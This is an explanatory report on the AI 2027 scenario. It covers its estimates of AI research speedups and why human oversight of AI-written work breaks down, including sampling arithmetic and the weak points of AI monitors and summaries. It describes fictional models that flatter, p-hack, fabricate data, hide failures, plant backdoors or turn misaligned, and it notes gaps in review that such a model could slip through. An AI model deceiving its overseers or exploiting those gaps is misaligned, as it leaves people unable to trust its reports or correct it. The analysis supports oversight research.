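# Automated AI research and the failure of human oversight in AI 2027

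## The scenario, the fictional company and the terms it uses for speed

*AI 2027* is a forecast about artificial intelligence, written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it online on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over the work of AI research, starting with the coding. Better AIs speed up the research, which in turn produces better AIs, and by September 2027 the company's algorithms improve about fifty times as fast as human researchers alone could improve them. By then the company's staff can barely follow the research, and they are losing control of the systems that do it. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company continues at full speed, and AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down and humans stay in charge.

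The authors work at or with the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He had written another scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which got a surprising amount right, including training runs costing $100 million and export controls on AI chips. AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean with the content. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote it in a livelier style. Lifland said in an August 2026 episode of the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the first draft dated from early 2024, more than a year before publication.

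The authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, which are four-hour simulations in which 8 to 14 people play through the development of advanced AI. The exercises begin in the story's April 2027 because the authors regard that as the last period that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction. Oversight collapses in the months after that. The authors also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster than they depict.

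The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the single most likely year for the scenario's events, but their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were later. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, as Alexander explained at launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, and admitted that they kept the date partly because changing it would have been annoying. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a supplement to the story, gave medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for the step at which AIs match the best human coders.

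### OpenBrain, DeepCent and the models

AI 2027 uses the fictional company OpenBrain to represent whichever American company leads the field, with its competitors three to nine months behind. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has about half as much compute, the computing power used to train AIs, run them and carry out experiments. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of OpenBrain's best model, and by September DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain's leaders cite that narrow lead whenever someone proposes slowing down.

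Four OpenBrain models carry the plot up to the point where the endings divide:

- Agent-1 arrives in late 2025. It is good at many things and especially good at helping with AI research.
- Agent-2, from January 2027, nearly matches the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments. In research taste, the skill of choosing which questions to pursue and reading what the results mean, it is only as good as an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile.
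- Agent-3, from March 2027, codes better than any human. It also reasons partly in what the authors call neuralese, vectors of numbers that people cannot read.
- Agent-4, from September 2027, is better at AI research than any human, even one copy at a time. It is also misaligned: its goals differ from those its developers intended.

OpenBrain does not release Agent-2, and few people know what it can do. Kokotajlo and colleagues put this inner circle at 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials, who would have to notice if something went wrong. Of the 200 employees, 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 on alignment, the effort to give the models the intended goals.

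Everything the scenario sets in 2027 is fiction, and as of December 2026 that year has not begun. This report covers the story's events first, then the real record of AI research speed.

### The progress multiplier

AI improves because companies use more compute and find better algorithms for turning compute into capable models. AI 2027's main measure of speed, the AI R&D progress multiplier, covers only progress in algorithms. This progress includes big changes of approach, such as the move from game-playing systems to large language models, as well as small efficiency gains.

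In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define the multiplier by comparing two versions of the same company. One uses the latest AIs in its research for a week. The other may not use AIs newer than 2024 to speed up its algorithmic work, and neither may add much compute. If the second company needs *N* weeks to make the same algorithmic progress, the multiplier is *N*. In early 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, so a week of research with the latest AIs produces as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without them.

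The multiplier counts everything that research involves, including the time experiments take to run, and it is relative to the speed of ordinary human research. AI 2027 gives an example in which human research halves the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after 5 to 10 years, the AIs run into the same limits after 18 to 37 days. By then the cost has halved five to ten times, to between a thirtieth and a thousandth of its starting level, and it levels off. A high multiplier therefore means that a company gets through the available improvements quickly, but it doesn't determine how many there are.

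### Copies, thinking speed, task speed and overall progress

The story contains several other large numbers that are easy to mistake for the multiplier.

One is the number of copies, or running instances of a model. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027 and 300,000 of Agent-4 in September. A copy is less than a worker, since a single coding agent may use several copies at once. The authors equate the 200,000 copies with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, which implies four copies per coder. (A footnote by Kokotajlo and colleagues gives an average of roughly eight, which does not fit.)

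Thinking speed is how fast one copy reasons compared with a person. It is about 30x in March and 50x in September. AI 2027 assumes that humans think at ten words per second, so 50x is 500 words per second.

A company with a fixed stock of chips can run more copies of a model if each copy runs more slowly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* works through an example with a thousand of the specialised chips forecast for 2027. With as many copies as memory allows, the chips could run 440,000, each producing 45 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. Alternatively, OpenBrain could spread each instance of the model over ten chips and serve only 1,000 copies, at 1,350 tokens per second each. Spreading each instance over many more chips isn't worthwhile, because the chips spend too long passing data to each other. The number and speed of OpenBrain's copies therefore depend partly on how it chooses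 to use its hardware.

Speed at finishing tasks is a separate measure. Kokotajlo and Lifland require their superhuman coder to finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder, but they note that it need not think or write 30 times faster. It could think more slowly than that if it made fewer false starts. The definition counts only time spent on cognitive work, not time spent waiting for experiments. The story somewhat blurs the distinction between task speed and thinking speed, because in March 2027 it uses 30x for both the coders' output and the copies' thinking.

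None of these speeds translates directly into research speed. Fifty thousand top coders at 30x nominally supply the labour of 1.5 million people, but they raise OpenBrain's multiplier only to 4, because coding is one part of the work, experiments still take time to run, and each additional coder helps less than the one before. The September figures for thinking speed and the multiplier are easy to confuse because both are about 50. The first means that each copy experiences roughly a year of working time every week, and the second means that OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Without the shortage of compute for experiments, 300,000 superhuman researchers thinking that fast would push the multiplier well above 50.

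AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to algorithms and half to compute, and in the story compute keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of *m* on algorithmic progress therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of about (*m* + 1)/2. AI 2027 rounds this to half the multiplier, so 4x on algorithms gives roughly 2x overall, and 10x gives about 5x. By the same rule, September's 50x would mean AI improving about 25 times as fast as normal.

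| Month in the story | Main model | Copies | Thinking speed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | not given | not given | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | not given | not given | 3x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30x | 4x |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | not given | 10x |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | not given | not given | 25x |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | about 50x | 50x |

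These numbers are rough. The compute supplement lists 300,000 copies in the first quarter of 2027 and 500,000 in the third, well above the story's counts. Lifland said on AXRP that the forecast of how fast AI would improve helped the team space out the milestones, but was mainly a way to explain reasoning they already had. The multipliers are based on small surveys and a lot of intuition.

### The milestones

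AI 2027 divides the AIs' rise into four levels of ability. The dates are from the race ending, and the definitions are from Kokotajlo and Lifland.

- Superhuman coder, March 2027. Using 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many coding agents as it has human researchers, and each agent finishes the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder.
- Superhuman AI researcher, August 2027. The same holds for all the cognitive work of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
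- Superintelligent AI researcher, November 2027. The AI is far better than the best human researcher. The authors measure the distance in doublings of the value of a researcher's work, and they put the AI twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the company's median one.
- Artificial superintelligence, December 2027. The AI has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

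The story goes from automated coding to superintelligence in nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own median estimate for that stretch was about a year. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no growth in training compute, their 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Their interval for the superhuman AI researcher was much narrower, from March 2027 to March 2028. That step matters more for oversight, because the AIs then no longer need people to choose the experiments.

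### What oversight requires

Oversight means people's ability to see what the AIs do, judge it, decide what to do about it and stop it in time. OpenBrain does not lose these four abilities all at once.

To see what the AIs are doing, people need access to the AIs' work and reasoning in a readable form. Agent-3 already writes so much that people can look at only a small fraction of it.

Judging research is harder, because an overseer has to tell good work from bad and honest reports from those that only look honest. A person can have a complete record of an experiment and still be unable to tell whether it supports the conclusion.

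Deciding requires someone with the authority to act, sometimes on incomplete evidence and despite real downsides. Stopping means carrying out the decision, for instance by shutting down a model while that is still possible. In October 2027, a committee of company managers and government officials can still order OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, but in the race ending it votes 6–4 to continue.

The different kinds of speed strain human oversight in different ways. More copies and faster thinking give people more work to see and judge. A higher multiplier gives them less time to decide, since research continues while they deliberate and the next model may be ready before they have finished arguing about the current one.

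## April 2025: how the authors estimated a fiftyfold research speedup

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier at each of the four milestones: 5x for a superhuman coder, 25x for a superhuman AI researcher, 250x for a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000x for artificial superintelligence. They did not separately calculate Agent-4's 50x in September, which falls between the second and third estimates.

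They used these multipliers to turn research effort into dates. They guessed how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or more compute, then divided that time by the multiplier, which rises along the way. For example, their median for getting from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher is 19 years of human work, which would take about three and a half months as the multiplier rises from 25x to 250x.

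### From faster coding to 5x

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into choosing experiments, which takes research taste, and implementing them, which means writing the code, running it and monitoring the run. A superhuman coder takes over the implementation, while human scientists still choose most of the experiments.

The authors assume that such coders make coding about 100 times faster. They then list five effects of cheap, fast coding and guess a range for each, to estimate how much of that gain remains when research still has to wait for experiments and human decisions. The midpoints below are geometric (the square root of the product of the low and high figures), which suits factors that are multiplied together.

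| Effect | Guessed range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5–3x | 2.12x |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2–2x | 1.55x |
| Less waste | 1.2–2x | 1.55x |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1–1.5x | 1.28x |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8–1x | 0.89x |
| All five multiplied | | 5.8x |

Flexible prioritisation has the largest effect and is the least obvious. Suppose a company gives its most important team 20% of its compute. Today, giving that team all the compute would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle or do less important work while the team wrote its next experiment. Once coding takes almost no time, the next experiment can start soon after the last one ends, so the team can work about five times as fast with all the compute.

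The other gains also come from getting more research out of the same chips. With plenty of coding labour, a company can redesign experiments to run at a smaller scale, test more variables at once, check the code for bugs before a run, and stop a run once the answer is clear. The authors say that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. The last factor reduces the speedup, because the coders are copies of one model and share its blind spots.

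The authors' own simulation also gave 5.8x, with a 90% interval of 3.4x to 10x. They thought the true figure could be higher, because the list leaves out any help the coders give with choosing experiments, or lower, because the same method produced an implausible figure for the next milestone. They settled on 5x and called it just a guess.

The story uses 4x. A note in *AI 2027* calls this an uncertain best guess based on the same reasoning, but doesn't explain the difference. The difference probably arose because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their forecasts after settling the story's timeline. It hardly matters because the interval is so wide.

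### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher in three ways.

In one approach, they multiplied the coder's 5x speedup by seven more guesses, including 2–8x for having far more minds to think about which experiments to run and 1.5–5x for having better minds. The result was 417x, with a 90% interval of 130x to 1,900x. They rejected it because it felt too high.

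I think they were right to be suspicious of the method, since gains on such a list probably overlap. For example, a company that has already shrunk an experiment saves less by stopping it early. But the 5x estimate for the superhuman coder comes from the same kind of list, and they mostly kept that result.

For their second estimate, the authors imagine replacing each researcher at the company with a digital copy who works 30 times as fast, while leaving the compute unchanged. For each hour that the copies spend thinking, the chips do only a thirtieth as much work as before. The authors then ask how much a researcher would slow down with a thirtieth of the compute.

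Using poll answers, the authors judged that a frontier researcher with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of normal speed. A thirtyfold cut is equivalent to about 1.48 tenfold cuts, so speed falls to 0.4^1.48, or about 26% of normal. Kokotajlo and Lifland give 22%, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. Multiplying 22% by thirty gives roughly 7x, while the correct figure gives nearly 8x. The authors then adjust the 7x for the other ways superhuman AI researchers differ from sped-up staff.

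| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast with the same compute | 7x | 7x |
| There are also 30 times as many researchers | 3x | 21x |
| All of them are as good as the company's best | 2.5x | 53x |
| They are near-copies of each other | about 0.5x | 26x |

The authors arrived at the 3x for extra researchers by brainstorming what those researchers could do without more chips. The researchers could put more thought into designing each experiment, watch it as it runs, debate the results, and pursue work that needs little compute, such as theory. The authors give a range of 1.5x to 6x.

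For quality, the authors asked researchers how much faster a company would go if everyone were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25x. A real company already has some of its best people, so the authors counted only half of that gain on a log scale, which gives 2.5x, the square root of 6.25. For the loss from the AIs' lack of diversity, they made what they call a wild guess of between 0.28x and 0.95x.

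The total is 26x, with a 90% interval of 8x to 139x. Lifland would have raised the initial 7x to about 10x because AIs don't sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred to leave it at 7x.

The remaining estimate uses a survey of AI company employees, who considered almost the same scenario, with 30 AI copies of each person working 30 times as fast and compute growing as usual. Their answers averaged about 5x for overall progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to estimate algorithmic progress alone, then multiplied by the same 2.5x for quality. After simulation, the result was 24x, with a 90% interval of 5x to 112x.

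They trusted these last two estimates more than the list, were surprised at how closely the two agreed, and chose 25x. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates include the same 2.5x. The intervals are also very wide. A year's worth of algorithmic progress takes six and a half weeks at 8x and less than three days at 139x.

### How much weight the surveys bear

The numbers come from four small surveys. The largest, an informal Twitter poll with 185 responses, matters least because the calculation needs the effect of having less compute, and the poll asked how much faster people's research would go with ten times more. The median answer was between 1.2x and 2x.

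Six AI safety researchers answered that question in a Slack poll. Their median answer was 60% of normal speed with a tenth of the compute, and individual answers ranged from 20% to no slowdown for theoretical work. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because frontier research depends more on compute than the respondents' work did. The adjustment is reasonable but has a large effect. With 60%, the 7x would have been 14x, and the final 26x would have been about 50x.

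The 6.25x is based on a survey of eight current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, all friends of the authors. This survey matters the most of the four because its result is used in two of the three estimates for 25x and in the 250x in the next step. In March 2024, five current or former employees of frontier companies answered the question about 30 fast copies, with answers from 1.5x to 20x.

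All these people were guessing about conditions nobody had worked under. Their answers are some evidence that scarce compute would not stop a much larger and faster research staff from speeding up progress, but they are too imprecise to show whether the speedup would be 25x rather than 10x or 60x. Better evidence came only with measurements of AI-assisted research, which began to accumulate in 2026.

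### From 25x to 250x, with September in between

The superintelligent AI researcher is two median-to-best jumps above the superhuman one. The eight respondents put one such jump at 3.25x when they considered only research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this figure because they expect implementation to matter little by then. Two jumps give 3.25 squared, or about 10x, which raises the superhuman researcher's 25x to 250x.

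Squaring makes the result sensitive to the survey. A survey answer of 2x would have given 100x, and 5x would have given 625x. The calculation also assumes that research taste can improve well beyond the best human's and that each improvement helps as much as it does among humans. The authors argue that ability among researchers is heavily skewed, with no sign of levelling off at the top, and that it would be a coincidence if the best living researcher were at the limit. They guess that the limit for choosing experiments is at least a thousand times the ability of top humans. For artificial superintelligence, they multiply the 250x by a further 8x, a rough guess, to get 2,000x.

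In *AI 2027*, the multiplier is 25x in August, and the superintelligent AI researcher arrives in November. A steady exponential rise from 25x to 250x between those dates gives 54x in September, close to the story's 50x. The same calculation from 4x in March to 25x in August gives 12x in June, where the story has 10x. The 50x figure also fits Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and so past the 25x milestone.

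### Why millions of researchers yield only 50x

In September, 300,000 AI copies think 50 times as fast as people, so they equal 15 million researchers working at human speed. Even if it takes four copies to make up one worker, as in March, they equal nearly 4 million. Kokotajlo and Lifland project a human research staff of roughly 1,700. Research labour therefore grows by a factor of thousands, while algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of 50.

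OpenBrain is short of compute for experiments. The authors expect it to have the equivalent of about 10 million H100s, the standard AI chip of 2024, and in June it spends a quarter of its compute on experiments. That quarter would come to about 1,500 chips each for 1,700 human researchers, but only a sixth of a chip each for 15 million. For a copy, waiting a day for an experiment is also like a human waiting 50 days.

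More labour can still make each experiment more informative, but with diminishing returns. Most of the rise from 25x towards 250x has to come from better taste, because a researcher who picks experiments that are twice as informative learns twice as much from the same chips.

The thinking speed of 50x matches the research multiplier only by coincidence. The thinking speed depends on how OpenBrain uses its hardware, not on a survey, so someone can accept it and still reject the multiplier. If scarce compute limited the research speedup to 10x, 300,000 copies would still produce text and code at 50 times human speed, and people would still have to check that output.

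### The objection from compute

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a dispute with sceptics about this bottleneck. The sceptics accept that smarter researchers could use compute more efficiently, but say AIs would then have to be smarter than human researchers before any explosion began. Alexander answers that even when compute is fixed, intelligence and speed give many small boosts that compound.

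How far labour can stand in for compute is a standard question in economics. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used two standard formulas to work out how much faster coding adds to the value of research. One is the Cobb-Douglas function, which METR describes as similar to what the AI Futures Project assumes for labour and compute. The poll-based 40% corresponds to this version:

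progress = labour^0.6 × compute^0.4

Labour and compute both start at 1. A tenfold cut in compute leaves 40% of the speed, and thirty times the labour gives nearly eight times the speed, as in the thought experiment. The formula puts no ceiling on speed, and additional labour always increases it.

METR's other formula, constant elasticity of substitution (CES), is more general and allows one input to be a poor substitute for the other. A version with an elasticity of 0.5, fitted to the same 40%, is:

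progress = 1 / (0.83/labour + 0.17/compute)

Thirtyfold labour now speeds up research by about 5x, and no amount of labour speeds it up by more than 6x. Both curves fit the poll, but they give different speedups at the amounts of labour the scenario relies on.

The Slack poll is weak evidence for the sceptics. Its median respondent expected a tenfold cut in compute to slow research by a factor of 1.7, but a tenfold increase to speed it up by a factor of only 1.18. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the two factors would be equal. One would expect them to differ if researchers need labour and compute together. But six respondents are too few to settle the matter, and their answers may also reflect how slowly a team can adapt to a sudden increase in chips.

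The authors mainly reply that better research taste makes the same compute more valuable, so a ceiling of 6x becomes 60x for an AI that chooses experiments ten times as well. They point to the eight respondents, who saw a sixfold difference between median and best researchers on the same compute, and to the very high pay of top researchers. The remaining disagreement is about how far AI taste can exceed human taste, and how soon. Lifland similarly distinguished coding from taste on AXRP, saying that unlimited coding labour alone gives a speedup of about 15x in the team's newer model, and that a very fast intelligence explosion would have to come mostly from taste.

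### Steps that AIs can't hurry

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI doesn't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can go at most ten times as fast. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, raised this objection in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. One of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that the analysis accounted for such bottlenecks and "stands firm", but added that the team was very uncertain.

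Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the 10x limit holds only if researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. If implementation took half of researchers' time and AI didn't speed it up at all, AI could still more than double the speed of research by picking much better experiments, because the company would need fewer of them. A superhuman AI researcher is also, by definition, 30 times faster at every cognitive task in AI research, so no slow human task remains. Newman conceded in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* that he had misread that definition. He still found the highest speedups hard to accept, but said his intuition might be wrong.

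The reply works better for the 25x than for the 5x. With a superhuman coder, people still choose the experiments, and Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* points out that engineers spend much of their time on work other than coding. Newman argues that automating 80% of their work would fall well short of a fivefold speedup, since progress also depends on compute and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland get their 5x mostly from using the chips better, so their estimate depends on whether automated coding saves that much compute, rather than on the share of engineers' hours that AI takes over.

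Newman also doubts that a company can do everything inside its own data centres. Waymo spent many years improving its self-driving cars by testing them on roads. When it rented a parking lot in San Francisco, idle cars gathered there at night and honked at one another, which no one seems to have anticipated. AIs advancing quickly towards superhuman ability in every field would have little time to learn from surprises like this. The objection is stronger against December's superintelligence than against September's 50x speedup, because AI research is one of the few fields where most of the testing happens on computers.

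### Diminishing returns

Research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and Kokotajlo and Lifland account for this in their estimates of human working time. They assume that humans would have accumulated about 10 years of research by the time AIs match a median OpenBrain researcher, and would need 5 more to reach the superhuman AI researcher, which increases the total by half. The next milestone is twice as far away, so the total has to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which gives the 19 years. If the first step took 10 years instead of 5, the second would take 60 instead of 19. Their 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years, so the speed of research is not the only major source of uncertainty in the dates.

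The key number is *r*, which is how many times the value of the AIs' labour doubles each time the total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and if it is below 1, the process fades unless compute grows. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply an *r* of about 4. Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of AI takeoff in 2023, put it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI think it is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. In that case, an explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient.

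The authors say their figure is higher because others mostly measure how much cheaper it has become to match old systems, and so miss abilities that old methods could not have reached at any price. They admit that this disagreement is based mainly on intuition.

Lifland has also acknowledged a mistake about diminishing returns in the separate forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. He explained on AXRP that the team had assumed AIs that double researchers' speed also double the pace of progress from one year to the next. They do not, because later researchers face harder problems. The takeoff forecast avoids this error by comparing humans and AIs at the same stage of research.

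### Guesswork, and the later models

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their takeoff forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Some of the parameter estimates are Kokotajlo's and others are Lifland's, and they did not have time to estimate each one independently. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch, whom they had asked for a second opinion, expected slower progress. The forecasters' combined estimate for getting from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher was a year, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3 years.

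The team replaced both forecasts that month with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the authors now expect smaller speedups before that point. In the new model, a fast takeoff depends on how quickly research taste improves as AIs get better, relative to how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

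Lifland stated the condition more precisely on AXRP. When software becomes ten times more efficient, the resulting AIs have better taste, which multiplies the company's research effort by 10 to the power of *M*. The next tenfold gain requires total past research to grow by a factor of 10 to the power of *β*. If *M* is greater than *β*, effort grows faster than the difficulty, and better taste alone is enough to accelerate progress. If *M* is smaller, progress slows unless something else, such as growth in compute, sustains it.

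The team estimates *M* partly from surveys of how much researchers differ in taste, so the new model still depends on the kind of evidence behind the 250x. With Lifland's parameters, it gives a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year. He raises this to 30% to account for factors outside the model, such as a shift towards research that needs less compute. He therefore considers the story's nine months plausible, but slower outcomes more likely.

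In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project accounted for the time it takes to train a model, which earlier versions had left out. A better algorithm produces a better AI only after the company has trained a model with it, and training takes time however fast the research goes. This change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. One forecaster on the team also allowed a 25% chance that there are unknown steps nobody can speed up, in which case AIs would need at least six months to get from automated coding to matching top experts in virtually every field. Another change favored a faster takeoff. After early results from a new test of research taste, Lifland raised his estimate of the gap in taste between a median and a top researcher from 3.7x to 4x.

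## March to May 2027: AI output exceeds what people can review

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts running 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, and in April its safety team tries to work out whether Agent-3 is trustworthy. Agent-3 is better than most people at machine learning and works much faster. People need several days to double-check a day of its work, and they can monitor only a small fraction of what it writes. Agent-2 and other weaker AIs read the rest, looking for things like code that would help Agent-3 escape.

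AI 2027 doesn't specify whether a day's work means the output of one copy or of all 200,000, or how many people check it. Either way, the reviewers fall behind. If they need three days to check each day of output, then after 30 days they have checked 10 days' worth. The other 20 would take them 60 more days, while the copies keep working. Three times as many reviewers could keep pace, but only until OpenBrain added more copies, as it does by June.

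Agent-3's work needs checking because the model flatters its users and covers up evidence of failure. It sometimes makes weak results look exciting by p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one looks significant. Before its honesty training, it even invents data. These incidents become rarer as training goes on, but the safety team can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or just better at lying. It passes honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, where researchers can easily tell which answers are honest.

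In May, OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense requires security clearances for everyone who works on its models, and the company sidelines or fires some employees, including AI safety sympathisers who might become whistleblowers. AI 2027 treats the lost headcount as only a modest setback because AIs do so much of the research. The loss probably hurts oversight more, since safety sympathisers are the people most likely to look for problems. Britain's AI Security Institute can't fill the gap, because OpenBrain agreed to show it models before deployment but counts only external release as deployment, so the institute still has no access to Agent-3.

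### How much 3,000 people could read

AI 2027 does not give a total for Agent-3's output. The rough calculation below uses the story's other numbers and is an illustration, not part of the forecast.

At 30 times human speed, each copy thinks at 300 words per second, or about 400 tokens if a token averages three-quarters of a word. If every copy runs all day, the total is:

200,000 copies × 400 tokens × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7 trillion tokens a day

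OpenBrain has roughly 3,000 employees. If all of them did nothing but read Agent-3's output for eight hours a day at 250 words per minute, a normal speed for easy prose, each would read 120,000 words, or 160,000 tokens. Together they would read 480 million tokens a day, about one in every 14,000 that Agent-3 produces.

Real reviewers would do worse, because nobody can check code or an experiment at 250 words per minute, and most employees don't know what the newest models can do. If only the 200 insiders read the output, they would cover one token in 216,000.

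However, most of the 7 trillion tokens would be rough working, some of it in neuralese, which people couldn't read. Reviewers could read only the finished code and reports. If these made up 1% of the total, 3,000 people could read one in 140 of those tokens.

### What a random sample catches

Suppose reviewers pick a random fraction *q* of the work to read, and the same fault occurs in *n* places. They miss any one of those places with probability 1 − *q*, and they miss all of them with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Their chance of finding the fault at least once is therefore:

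1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

| Places where the fault occurs | Chance of finding it, reading 1 in 14,000 | Chance of finding it, reading 1 in 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 51% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is a good way to find a model's habits. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a bad habit in Agent-3 would appear in thousands of places and reviewers would soon find it. This fits AI 2027, where the safety team notices the flattery and the p-hacking.

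Most rare faults do little damage, but a single backdoor, a hidden way into a computer system, can be enough to compromise it. A backdoor might occur only once in the AI's output, and reviewers who read one token in 140 would have a 0.7% chance of seeing it. To have a 50% chance, they would have to read half the output.

The formula also makes sampling look better than it is. It assumes reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognise only half, faults have to be about twice as common for reviewers to have the same chance of finding one. It also assumes the faults are scattered at random. If all thousand are in one project, reviewers who never open that project miss every one.

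If reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen pieces of work and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 10,000 are faulty. If the copies finish a million pieces a day, about 300 of them could still be faulty.

### Ways to check without reading everything

Reviewers can concentrate on work that could do the most harm, such as changes to security systems or to the training of the next model, instead of choosing at random. If 1% of Agent-3's finished work were this risky, that would be about 700 million tokens a day, and 3,000 people could skim more than two-thirds of it. But someone or something has to decide which work is risky, and nobody reads work wrongly marked as safe. Changes that each look harmless could also do damage together.

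Automatic tests can run on everything, however much the AIs write, but they catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes an interview with an engineer whose team had accepted an AI-written fix. The fix solved the original problem, but the team realised only afterwards that it would have broken the way people view mail about 99% of the time. Research is harder to test than code, because no standard test shows whether an experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it.

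OpenBrain's supervisors can also check research by having Agent-3 do an experiment, wiping its memory, and giving it the same experiment under a different description. If the results differ, something is wrong, but matching results don't rule out an error, because Agent-3 may have made the same mistake both times.

Summaries can be as short as reviewers need, but reviewers then learn of a problem only if it is in the summary. Agent-3's summaries would be unreliable because it covers up its failures. A different model could write them, but it would leave out any problem it missed. Reviewers can compare a sample of the summaries with the original work, but they could still miss problems left out of the others.

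AI monitors can read all the output, so they have a chance of catching a fault that occurs only once. But people still have to investigate what the monitors report. If OpenBrain's staff can read one token in 14,000 and the monitors flag one in 1,000, the staff receive 14 times as much as they can read. Most of the flags will also be false alarms if real faults are rare. For example, suppose a million pieces of work include ten bad ones, and a monitor catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. People then have to check about 10,000 reports, of which only nine are real. A stricter threshold for flagging would shorten the list but might drop some of the nine.

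Monitors also miss what they don't understand. In the story, Agent-2 keeps the human workload manageable, but it is less capable than the model it monitors. This problem gets worse in September.

### Whether people need to read everything

Oversight hasn't necessarily failed just because people read only one token in 14,000. Managers at large companies read only some of what their employees write, auditors examine a selection of transactions, and factories test a few items from each batch.

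But human companies have protections that OpenBrain lacks. Their employees have different goals and weaknesses. A large fraud usually needs several people to cooperate or keep quiet, and any of them might report it. Copies of Agent-3 have the same training, so if one copy would hide a failure, the others probably would too.

Managers can also check trusted people's work less closely. Some engineers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed used to do this, but they can no longer tell how carefully a colleague has looked at AI-written code. One now gives every change "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code".

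Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that a senior engineer used to be able to read code faster than a junior engineer could write it, so review kept up without anyone planning for it. AI agents now write code far faster than people can read it. Osmani is still optimistic, because the same agents can sort through the incoming changes.

Sampling is safest when mistakes show up quickly and people can undo them. If a company releases a product with a bug, customers complain and the company restores the old version. An AI that has learned to hide its failures may draw no complaints, and by May OpenBrain is using Agent-3 to help align its successor. People could leave most of Agent-3's work unread if they knew which parts would be hard to undo, but they would have to understand much of the research to know that.

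### Reviewing AI-written code in 2026

Code review is the closest real-world parallel, because AI companies already produce more code than their engineers can read closely. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. At ten minutes per change, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 625 people an eight-hour day.

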